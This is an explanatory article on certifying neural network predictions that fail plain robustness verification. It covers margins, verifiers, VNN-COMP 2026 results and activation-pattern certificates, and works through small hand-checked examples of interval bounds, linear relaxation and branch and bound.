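# Certifying neural network predictions that fail plain robustness verification

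## What does it mean to certify a prediction, and why do some inputs fail?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing alone, to establish how a trained network behaves. It grew out of program verification, which proves that software meets its specification. A network that recognises cats has no such specification, because nobody can define a picture of a cat mathematically. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) names robustness as the most studied of these. A network is robust if a small change to the input does not change the output class. Networks often lack this property. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a little vandalism on a stop sign can make a self-driving car miss it.

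Certifying a prediction means proving that the network's answer stays the same under any change to a particular input, up to a particular size. This fails for many inputs, either because the network does change its answer nearby or because the proof method is too weak or too slow. Several methods can still obtain a proof for such inputs at the same size of change, by adding information or by proving something weaker. The main one covers only those nearby inputs on which a chosen set of neurons is in the same on or off state. The usefulness of such a proof depends a good deal on why the ordinary one failed.

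### The classifier, the margin and the ball

A classifier takes an input, such as an image given as a list of pixel values, and computes one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network computes these scores through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A neuron is active on an input if its output is positive and inactive if it is zero. The last layer applies no ReLU, so scores can be negative. Verification starts after training has set the weights, and the weights stay fixed throughout.

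ReLU consists of two straight pieces. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its scores are linear functions of the input. Their slopes can change only where a neuron switches between active and inactive. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes this piecewise linearity as the foundation of the most successful family of exact verifiers.

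For an input x whose correct class is y, write f_j(x) for the score of class j. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

A positive margin means a correct prediction. A negative margin means that some other class has the highest score.

The perturbation ball around x contains every input that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. It is shaped like a box, but mathematicians use "ball" for all points within a fixed distance of a center, and distance here means the largest change to any single coordinate. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255 because common image files store brightness in 256 levels. With ε = 8/255, each pixel can move up or down by up to eight levels, independently of the others.

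The property makes sense only for small ε. Albarghouthi points out that if ε = 1, the ball around a handwritten 7 includes the all-black and all-white images, which no one would want classified as 7. Li and colleagues put the limit for handwritten digits at 0.5, where an attacker can turn any digit into the same uniform grey.

In its usual form, local robustness means that class y has the highest score for every x′ in the perturbation ball around x (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). In terms of the margin, the smallest value of m in the ball is greater than zero. Plain verification tries to prove this with no further condition on x′, so a single counterexample, an input in the ball that the network classifies differently, makes the statement false.

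Testing cannot prove that a prediction is robust, because the ball around an input contains too many points to check. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so its ball has 2^784 corners alone. A certificate also covers only the ball around one image, so each image needs its own.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with a single number x as input and two neurons:

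- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(x − 1)

Let the score of class A be h1 and the score of class B be 10·h2. For an input whose correct class is A, the margin is m = h1 − 10·h2. The network predicts class A when m is positive and class B when m is negative.

Between x = 0 and x = 1 only h1 is active, and the margin is simply x. Above x = 1 the second neuron switches on, and from there the margin falls by 9 for every unit of x. It reaches zero at x = 10/9, or about 1.11. (For x ≤ 0 both neurons are inactive and the scores tie at zero, but none of the balls below reach that far.)

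Now consider the input x = 0.8, where the margin is 0.8 and the prediction is A.

With ε = 0.3, the ball runs from 0.5 to 1.1. The margin is 0.5 at the left end, rises to 1 at x = 1, and drops to 1.1 − 10·0.1 = 0.1 at the right end. The smallest margin is 0.1, so every point in the ball belongs to class A and the prediction is robust.

With ε = 0.4 the ball runs from 0.4 to 1.2. At x = 1.2 the margin is 1.2 − 10·0.2 = −0.8, so x = 1.2 is a counterexample and the prediction is not robust. The network assigns class B only to the points above 1.11, which make up one ninth of the ball. Plain verification fails even though the prediction is unchanged on the other eight ninths.

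### What a verifier can return

A verifier takes a network, an input with its correct class, and ε. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) models it as a function that returns 1 if it proves robustness, −1 if it finds a counterexample, and 0 if the run is inconclusive.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false statement. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is still sound, so its proofs can be trusted, but it may fail to prove a true statement.

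*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which compute the smallest margin exactly, typically by splitting the problem into smaller cases, from incomplete verifiers, which compute a guaranteed lower bound on it that takes less computation. If the lower bound is positive, the true minimum is too, and the prediction is certified. If the bound is negative, the true minimum may still be positive, so the check is inconclusive. Albarghouthi calls this a one-sided check.

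For example, in the small network at ε = 0.3, a crude bound combines the smallest value of h1 in the ball (0.5) with the largest value of h2 (0.1), although no single input produces both. The result is 0.5 − 10·0.1 = −0.5. The true minimum is 0.1, so the prediction is robust, but the verifier fails to prove it.

No verifier so far is both fast and tight on large networks. Complete verification is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Looser bounds are faster to compute, but Li and colleagues cite a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a constant fraction of the largest ε that a complete verifier could certify.

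A certificate may not be an absolute guarantee, for two reasons. First, some methods give certificates that hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. The main one is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority class. Second, a proof that assumes exact real numbers may not hold on a computer that rounds. Li and colleagues report that two research groups found complete verifiers unsound under floating-point arithmetic, and that an attacker can exploit the rounding errors to fool the verifiers.

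### Three reasons for a failed certificate

A verifier may fail to certify an input because a counterexample exists, in which case the network is not robust at that input. It may also fail because its bound is too loose or it ran out of time, and then the network may still be robust there.

A faster computer or a better verifier will not help at x = 0.8 and ε = 0.4, because a counterexample shows that the statement to be proved is false. Any method that still issues a certificate there, for the same network and the same ε, must be certifying a different statement. According to Li and colleagues, effective attacks find counterexamples on networks with ordinary training with a probability of almost 100%.

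How loose a bound is depends on both the network and the verifier, so another verifier may certify an input that the first could not. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) states that which inputs count as certified depends on how tight the lower bound is. One of the tighter bounding methods solves a linear program, which can take hours or days per input on a typical image classifier. Li and colleagues report that this method still usually certifies an ε 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does.

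A timeout rate means little without the time limit and the network, and researchers set very different time limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows a complete verifier 45 seconds of case-splitting per query and records any query still undecided as unknown. In its main experiments, the unknown queries were 1% of the total on handwritten digits, 1.6% on traffic signs, 1% on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 5% on TaxiNet, a vision network for taxiing aircraft. Other work allows 1,000 seconds and still leaves more queries undecided, because its networks and properties are harder to verify.

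A results table with only a "not certified" column doesn't show why each input failed, which matters when judging any method that claims to rescue failed inputs. If the original statement was true and the bound was loose, a stronger verifier could also have rescued the input without weakening the statement, whereas no verifier could have proved the statement if a counterexample exists.

### From single inputs to accuracy figures

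Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly throughout the perturbation ball. Researchers usually can't measure robust accuracy exactly, so they report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and a verifier has proved it robust at that ε.

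*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in certificates, defines certified accuracy as a lower bound on robust accuracy and notes that robust accuracy at ε = 0 is standard accuracy. A misclassified input fails at every ε because it is its own counterexample, so neither robust nor certified accuracy can exceed standard accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, since any input for which they find a counterexample is not robust.

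### Where the tools stood in 2026

The best public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that has run since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 round. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all tools run on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, which discourages guessing. The main track had 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 benchmarks. Some concern properties other than robustness, such as whether a controller keeps a system stable.

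| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record. Vibecheck was new. Its makers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and it came within 3% of the winner's score without a single penalised answer.

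The networks range from aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with 300 neurons to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The verification tool α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, though some of these allow only one pixel to change. The same tool decided 123 of 200 problems on two deliberately small vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, when every pixel could change by up to 1/255.

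SuperSimple, a baseline entry in the competition, best shows the effect of loose bounds. It runs a standard attack, tries to prove the property with incomplete bounds, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. On a benchmark of 1,080 problems about a small sentence classifier, α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties and disproved the other 662. SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418 true properties. It failed to prove the other 257 entirely because its bounds were too loose.

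α,β-CROWN, one of the best tools, left 208 problems in the main track undecided, about 6%. That rate does not apply to ordinary inputs, because the people who submit benchmarks often remove the easy cases. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, they removed every image that a basic incomplete verifier could certify, and α,β-CROWN left 40 of the remaining 200 problems undecided.

Results on full test sets are more informative. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All six had undergone certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can prove its predictions robust. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy. This sum is an upper bound on robust accuracy because every other image has a counterexample.

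| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
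| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Overall, 2,994 of 60,000 runs (5%) timed out, but the rate differed greatly between rows. For the wide network at ε = 2/255, the gap between standard and certified accuracy is 25 percentage points. Timeouts account for about 14 of those points, so more than half of the correctly classified images without a certificate are undecided. For the narrower network at ε = 8/255, the gap is nearly 22 points. Timeouts account for little more than one of them, and the rest are images with real counterexamples. A better verifier could therefore certify many more images for the wide network but very few more for the narrower one.

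The timeouts also make it risky to rank networks by certified accuracy. At 2/255, the wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28% and the narrow one 66.04%. The wide network may still be more robust, because its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, while the narrow network's cannot exceed 72.62%.

Another weakness is that some answers cannot be checked. On the vision-transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT, which placed tenth overall, returned "proved" for all 200 problems, while the winner did so for 123. That may be a real advance on this kind of network. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, and in 2026 the organisers tightened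 that check by requiring the input to lie exactly inside the permitted region. The competition does not yet have an equivalent check for claimed proofs, but Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that can be checked separately.

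## How can an activation pattern make a failed input certifiable?

An activation pattern specifies which neurons must be active and which must be inactive, and leaves the rest free to be either. A verifier can use the pattern to narrow its task, proving that the network is right on the inputs in the perturbation ball that match the pattern rather than on the whole ball. If no counterexample matches the pattern, this narrower proof can succeed at an ε where plain verification must fail. Geng, Le and colleagues proposed this method in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (ICML 2023), starting from an objection to perturbation balls in general, not just the ones that fail.

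### The complaint about perturbation balls

Geng and colleagues call the usual practice of certifying balls around labelled images "data as specification", because only these images define what counts as correct. They object that the balls are too small to contain any other real image.

One example is a handwritten 1 from the test set of MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The closest training image is 0.5294 away, but a counterexample that the network classifies as an 8 is only 0.2 from that training image. Any ball that a verifier can certify around the training image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which leaves the test image far outside it. A more robust network would not help much, because no network can be robust on handwritten digits at a distance of 0.5 or more.

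Some of the same researchers checked this across the dataset in a follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang et al., 2024). They found that balls with ε = 0.2 covered none of the MNIST test images.

These distances overstate how different the images look. They measure the largest change to any single pixel, so moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can put two images almost the maximum distance apart, even though a person would hardly notice. The complaint also applies only to certificates prepared in advance, since an operator can run a verifier on each new image as it arrives, with a new ball around that image. Geng and colleagues, however, wanted a description of a whole class, computed once from the training data, that would also cover unseen images.

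### What it means to follow a pattern

The method builds on the observation that images of one class tend to switch many of the same neurons on and off in a trained network, even when their pixel values differ greatly. An activation pattern is a pair P = (A, D) of sets of neurons, with no neuron in both. An input follows P if every neuron in A is active on it and every neuron in D is inactive. Neurons in neither set can be active or inactive. R(P) is the set of all inputs that follow P.

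The small network from the previous section has two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 1). Fixing both neurons gives four possible patterns:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs that follow the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 < x ≤ 1 |
| active | active | x > 1 |
| inactive | active | none |

No input follows the last pattern, because x cannot be above 1 and below 0 at once. Larger networks also have many patterns that no input follows.

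Patterns have an order from specific to general. One pattern is more specific than another if it contains all the same requirements and some extra ones. "h1 active, h2 inactive" is more specific than "h1 active", which leaves h2 free and which every x above 0 follows. The most general pattern has no requirements, so every input follows it. Adding a requirement can only remove inputs from R(P), never add them. (The 2023 and 2024 papers write this order with the same ≤ sign pointing in opposite directions, which is easy to trip over when reading them together.)

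The shape of R(P) depends on which neurons the pattern fixes. If it fixes every neuron in the network, R(P) is a convex region with flat sides, and the network is linear on it. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves both properties for networks of any depth. If the pattern leaves some neurons free, R(P) is a union of such regions and may have dents or holes.

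Before Geng and colleagues, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) had already used patterns as conditions for a proof. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, they looked for patterns that guarantee a particular output. One of their examples is a network with inputs x1 and x2 whose first layer computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2). If the first neuron is active and the second inactive, the score of class 1 is 0.5·(x1 − x2) and the score of class 2 is its negative. Since x1 − x2 is positive, class 1 always wins. The inputs that follow this pattern form an infinite wedge, which contains both (1, −1) and (100, −100), although no ball of reasonable size around the first point would include the second.

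*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* illustrates the difference on a network that gives steering advice to unmanned aircraft. Certified balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of the situations in a head-on encounter where the network advises a weak left turn. Patterns taken from each of the three points separately covered 7.64% of those situations, a single pattern shared by all three covered 10.61%, and a pattern taken from all the points in the set covered 26.36%. The example covers only one network with very few inputs, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

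### How to find a class pattern

Ideally, a class would have a pattern that an input follows exactly when the network assigns it to that class. Geng and colleagues regard this as infeasible in most cases and settle for a pattern that most training inputs of the class share. Their algorithm only has to count. It runs the network on every training input with a given label and records, for each neuron, the share of those inputs on which the neuron is active. It then applies a threshold δ, the relaxing factor:

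- if the share is at least δ, the class pattern requires the neuron to be active
- if the share is at most 1 − δ, the class pattern requires the neuron to be inactive
- otherwise the neuron stays free

With δ = 0.99, for example, a neuron enters the pattern if it has the same state on at least 99% of the class's training inputs. The threshold has to be above 0.5, because at exactly 0.5 a neuron active on half of the inputs would have to be both active and inactive.

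The counting method takes little compute because it runs the network once per training input and needs no verifier. It gives one pattern per class across all layers, whereas the decision trees that Gopinath and colleagues used earlier find several patterns per class, each within one layer.

The name "relaxing factor" suggests that a lower δ gives a looser pattern, but the effect is the reverse. Lowering δ makes it easier for a neuron to enter the pattern, so the pattern gains requirements and fewer inputs follow it. Geng and colleagues give the data for a small example, a network with six neurons that separates 20 points on a plane into two classes. For the ten points of the red class, the rule gives these patterns at three values of δ:

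| Neuron | Active on | δ = 1.0 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | free | free | active |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | active | active | active |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | active | active | active |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | free | inactive | inactive |
| Points that follow the whole pattern | | 10 | 9 | 7 |

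(The red pattern printed in the paper has neurons 4 and 5 the other way round, which does not match the states listed beside it.)

The last row shows a gap between the paper's definition and its algorithm. The definition calls a pattern δ-relaxed if at least a share δ of the class's training inputs follow all of it. The algorithm applies δ to each neuron separately, and different inputs can be the exceptions for different neurons. In that row, δ is 0.8, but only 7 of the 10 points follow the whole pattern. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm is approximate, but the gap is large on a real network. For the digit 0 on an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* reports that the pattern at δ = 0.99 fixes 751 neurons and that 79.5% of the training images follow it, although the definition requires at least 99%. In principle the share could have been zero,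 because each of the 751 neurons allows up to 1% of the images as exceptions, and together these exceptions could include every image.

The choice of δ also affects how much a few odd images matter. At δ = 1.0, one mislabelled or badly drawn training image is enough to leave a neuron unconstrained. On a CIFAR-10 network, Geng and colleagues found that no pattern existed at δ = 1.0, so they had to use 0.99 or less.

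### Three properties to prove

A class pattern comes from statistics on training data, so it proves nothing without a verifier. Geng and colleagues define three properties for the verifier to check. In these properties, P_i is the pattern of class i, f_i is the score of class i, and B(x, ε) is the perturbation ball around x.

**Non-ambiguity.** No input follows the patterns of two different classes:

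R(P_i) ∩ R(P_j) = ∅ for all i ≠ j

**Pattern robustness.** Every input that follows a class's pattern gets that class, however far it is from any training image:

f_i(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in R(P_i) and every j ≠ i

**Pattern-augmented robustness.** Every input that follows the pattern and also lies in the perturbation ball gets the class:

f_i(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B(x, ε) ∩ R(P_i) and every j ≠ i

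Plain verification requires the inequality to hold for every x′ in B(x, ε), while pattern-augmented robustness requires it only for x′ in the intersection of B(x, ε) and R(P_i). A plain proof at some ε therefore implies the pattern-augmented property at that ε, and so does a proof of pattern robustness, which covers all of R(P_i). The pattern-augmented property implies neither of the other two, and for an input with a known counterexample it is often the only one of the three that could be true.

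Non-ambiguity, a sanity check on the patterns, holds automatically if one class requires a neuron to be active and the other requires it to be inactive. The 2023 paper states in one place that the property fails in this case, but correctly counts such pairs as trivially proved in its experiments. For other pairs, a verifier has to search for an input that follows both patterns. On MNIST, Geng and colleagues could construct such an input for every pair at δ = 1.0, and proved that none existed for any pair at δ = 0.99. If pattern robustness holds for every class, so does non-ambiguity, because each class would have to outscore the other on an input that followed both patterns.

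Making a pattern more specific can turn a false statement into a true one, but never the reverse, because the statement then covers fewer inputs. Lowering δ makes the pattern more specific, which helps certification, but a proof at a low δ is a weaker result than the same proof at a high δ.

Geng and colleagues give two reasons for the restriction. First, it concentrates the proof on valid inputs, since a large ball also contains many unrecognisable images and adversarial ones. This assumes that genuine images mostly follow their class pattern and that adversarial images mostly do not. The verifier does not prove that assumption, and an attacker could look for adversarial images that follow the pattern. Second, the restriction makes verification easier.

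### How a verifier handles a fixed neuron

The verifier in these experiments was Marabou, an open-source tool. It treats a network as a list of constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all together with a wrong answer. If it can show that no such input exists, the property is true. For each neuron, let z be the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU and a the output. A neuron's constraints then depend on its state in the pattern:

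- free: a = max(0, z)
- active: a = z and z ≥ 0
- inactive: a = 0 and z ≤ 0

Free neurons make verification slower because max(0, z) is not linear. When z can be positive or negative in the ball, a complete verifier may have to split the problem in two and solve each case separately. With n such neurons there can be 2^n cases, and *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the solver that Marabou developed from, reports that a naive encoding runs into this growth in practice. Once a neuron is fixed, its constraints are linear and it needs no split. The digit-0 pattern above fixes 751 of 1,024 neurons, so at most 273 remain to be split. If a pattern fixes every neuron, the remaining problem is a linear program.

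A complete verifier creates the same two linear cases when it splits a neuron, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes. It then has to prove the property in both cases. With an activation pattern, the verifier proves the property in only one case, which saves time but weakens the claim.

The method is simple to add to existing tools. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that already stores each ReLU as active, inactive or unfixed, and splits by changing the bounds on a variable. Fixing a neuron in advance uses the same machinery. The verifier also checks the wrong classes one at a time, so ten digits require nine searches. A proof can therefore succeed against some classes and fail against others. For example, the verifier might prove that the network never mistakes a particular 1 for a 3 under the pattern, though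 the network may still mistake it for an 8.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) automates a related procedure with Marabou. The tool first tries to prove a pattern over a box around all the training inputs that follow it. If any of the searches finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the tool narrows the neuron values to those of a single training input, and then narrows the input to that one point. The last step always succeeds, because a single correctly classified point contains no counterexample. A report that such a tool "proved" a pattern therefore means little unless it also gives the size of the final region.

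By definition, a neuron is active only if its output is positive, but the constraint z ≥ 0 also admits zero. The verifier therefore checks slightly more inputs than it needs to. Its proofs remain valid, but it can report a false problem at the boundary. An appendix to the 2023 paper contains an example, a non-ambiguity check for a network with two inputs between 0 and 0.3. One pattern requires 0.1·x0 − 0.6·x1 to be positive, and the other requires 4.2·x0 − 4.2·x1 to be zero or less. No input in that range satisfies both. If "positive" is replaced with "at least zero", the point (0, 0) satisfies both, and a solver would return it as an ambiguous input.

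Until recently, verifiers had no common format for constraining neurons inside a network. Gopinath and colleagues had to modify the solver's code to do this for their 2019 experiments. VNN-LIB, the language in which most verifiers read their problems, allowed constraints only on a network's inputs and outputs. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced in December 2025 that the language now covered hidden layers. Under the formal rules in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a problem file can declare the output of any internal node as a variable and constrain it like any other. Individual verifiers still have to add support, and the standard allows partial support. A pattern also applies only to the trained network it came from. After retraining, a neuron may respond to something else, so someone has to mine and prove the pattern again.

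### The small network at ε = 0.4

Plain verification failed for the small network at x = 0.8 and ε = 0.4 because x = 1.2 is a counterexample. Now add the pattern "h1 active, h2 inactive". The verifier has to look for a number x that satisfies all of these constraints:

- 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 1.2 (x is in the ball)
- h1 = x and x ≥ 0 (h1 is active)
- h2 = 0 and x − 1 ≤ 0 (h2 is inactive)
- h1 − 10·h2 ≤ 0 (the margin is not positive, so class A fails to win)

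The third line limits x to at most 1, so only the inputs from 0.4 to 1.0 remain. On these inputs the margin equals x, so it is at least 0.4. The last line requires x ≤ 0, so no input satisfies all the constraints and the proof succeeds.

Anyone can check this proof by reading the inequalities. For larger problems, Wu and colleagues describe an optional mode in which Marabou writes out such contradictions as a certificate for a separate checker, though the mode does not yet work with all of the tool's features.

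The network still assigns x = 1.2 to class B, and an attacker who can move the input by 0.4 can still reach that point. The proof covers three quarters of the ball. The remaining quarter, from 1.0 to 1.2, contains all the counterexamples, which begin at about 1.11. Because h2 switches on before the prediction changes, the pattern also excludes the inputs between 1.0 and 1.11, which the network classifies correctly.

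A larger ε is weaker evidence of robustness in a pattern-augmented certificate than in a plain one. In the small network, the margin equals x, which is positive, on every input that follows the pattern. Pattern robustness therefore holds, and the pattern-augmented proof at x = 0.8 succeeds for ε = 0.4, 4 and 40. Beyond ε = 0.8, the set of certified inputs stops growing because the pattern confines it to the range from 0 to 1. The same can happen on real networks. Geng and colleagues proved pattern robustness for the digit 1 on MNIST over the entire input space. Once such a proof exists, the largest ε at which the pattern-augmented version holds does not measure the network's robustness.

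Whether the proof succeeds depends on which pattern the training data produce. Suppose class A has 100 training inputs between 0 and 1.11, and three of them are above 1. Then h1 is active on all 100 and h2 on three. At δ = 1.0, the class pattern only requires h1 to be active. The counterexample x = 1.2 follows this pattern, so the proof at ε = 0.4 fails. At δ = 0.95, the pattern also requires h2 to be inactive. The proof then succeeds, but the three training inputs above 1 no longer follow the pattern of their own class.

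For inputs like those three, the formal property can be true but uninformative. For example, the network correctly assigns x = 1.08 to class A with a margin of 0.28. With ε = 0.05, the ball runs from 1.03 to 1.13 and contains a counterexample at 1.13. But h2 is active throughout the ball, so no input in the ball follows the pattern. The property covers only inputs that follow it, so it is true because there are none. The definition in the 2023 paper requires the network to predict class i at x but does not require x to follow the pattern of class i. A certificate is informative only if x follows the pattern. Running the network once on x shows whether it does.

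## Is the pattern only a way round an incomplete verifier?

An activation pattern can make it possible to certify an input whose ball contains a counterexample, but it can also do this for a robust input that a stronger verifier could have certified without the pattern. Both cases occur at x = 0.8 in a small network with h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 1) and margin m = h1 − 10·h2. The ball contains a counterexample when ε = 0.4. When ε = 0.3 it contains none, but whether a verifier can prove this depends on how it computes its bounds.

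### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest incomplete verifier. It goes through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's value. To get the upper limit, it multiplies positive weights by the previous layer's upper limits and negative weights by its lower limits, then adds up the results and the constant. For the lower limit, it swaps the two sets of limits. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) estimates that IBP takes roughly as much computation as two to four ordinary runs of the network, which is very little for a proof.

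For x = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the calculation is:

- x lies between 0.5 and 1.1
- h1 lies between 0.5 and 1.1
- x − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.1, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.1
- m is at least 0.5 − 10·0.1 = −0.5

The bound is negative although the true minimum is 0.1, because the intervals keep no record of which input produced which value.

### Linear relaxation of a ReLU

A linear relaxation keeps that record by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Let z be the sum that goes into a ReLU, h the output, and l and u the lowest and highest values of z in the ball. If l is at least zero, then h = z throughout the ball. If u is at most zero, then h = 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable and needs no approximation. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and for these Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete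 Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual pair of lines:

- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve
- h ≥ α·z, where the verifier can choose any α between 0 and 1

The area between these lines and the true curve is the relaxation error. CROWN, a widely used incomplete verifier, passes such lines through the whole network to get a linear lower bound on the margin. Later versions tune each α to make the bound as high as possible.

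In the small network, h1 is stable and equals x. h2 is unstable, with l = −0.5 and u = 0.1, so its upper line is h2 ≤ (x − 0.5)/6. Since the margin subtracts h2, this is the line that matters:

m ≥ x − 10·(x − 0.5)/6 = 5/6 − (2/3)·x

The right-hand side falls as x grows, so it is smallest at x = 1.1, where it equals 0.1. The bound is positive, so it certifies the prediction over the whole ball without using a pattern or changing the claim.

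The relaxation is still quite inaccurate in the middle of the ball. At x = 1 the true margin is 1, but the bound is only 0.17. This doesn't matter here because the margin is smallest at x = 1.1, where the upper line meets the ReLU curve. In a large network with thousands of unstable neurons, the smallest margin rarely falls at such a point, and the errors add up.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns an incomplete verifier into a complete one by splitting the problem until the bounds are good enough. In outline:

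1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the ball. If it is positive, stop with a proof.
2. Look for a counterexample, for instance by running the network on the input where the bound is lowest. If there is one, stop.
3. Choose an unstable neuron and split the ball into the inputs on which it is active and those on which it is inactive.
4. Repeat the procedure on each part.

The verifier proves the property only when every part has a positive bound, and a counterexample in any part disproves it. The method is complete because the network is linear once every neuron's state is fixed, so the verifier can then compute the minimum exactly.

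Splitting on h2 at ε = 0.3 gives two parts:

| Part | Inputs | Margin | Interval bound | Bound from the linear form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2 inactive | 0.5 to 1.0 | x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h2 active | 1.0 to 1.1 | 10 − 9x | 0 | 0.1 |

The linear form gives the exact lowest margin over both parts, 0.1. Intervals give a better bound than before, but it is zero, and certification needs a positive bound. Also cutting the input range at x = 1.05 would give interval bounds of 0.5 and 0.05, which are enough to certify the prediction.

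*Closing the Loop* (2026), on neural networks that control physical systems, describes both kinds of split and defines a subproblem as a region of inputs and a set of fixed neuron states. Splitting the input range works well for a controller with a few inputs but is infeasible for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and halving the range of each would produce 2^3072 boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore mostly split on neurons.

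*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through a slightly larger example, with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. Linear bounds show that the margin is at least −0.1663, and a linear program improves this to −0.0942. The linear program also shows that one of the neurons is always active in the permitted region, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it. Splitting on another neuron gives a bound of 0.0001 when that neuron is inactive, which is just enough to prove that case. When it is active, the bound rises only from −0.0942 to −0.0941, so the verifier has to split again.

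### Choosing which neuron to split

The number of parts can double with every level of splitting. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), verifiers recompute the bounds after each split partly to limit this growth. Their speed also depends heavily on which neurons they split, and several groups worked on how to choose those neurons in 2026.

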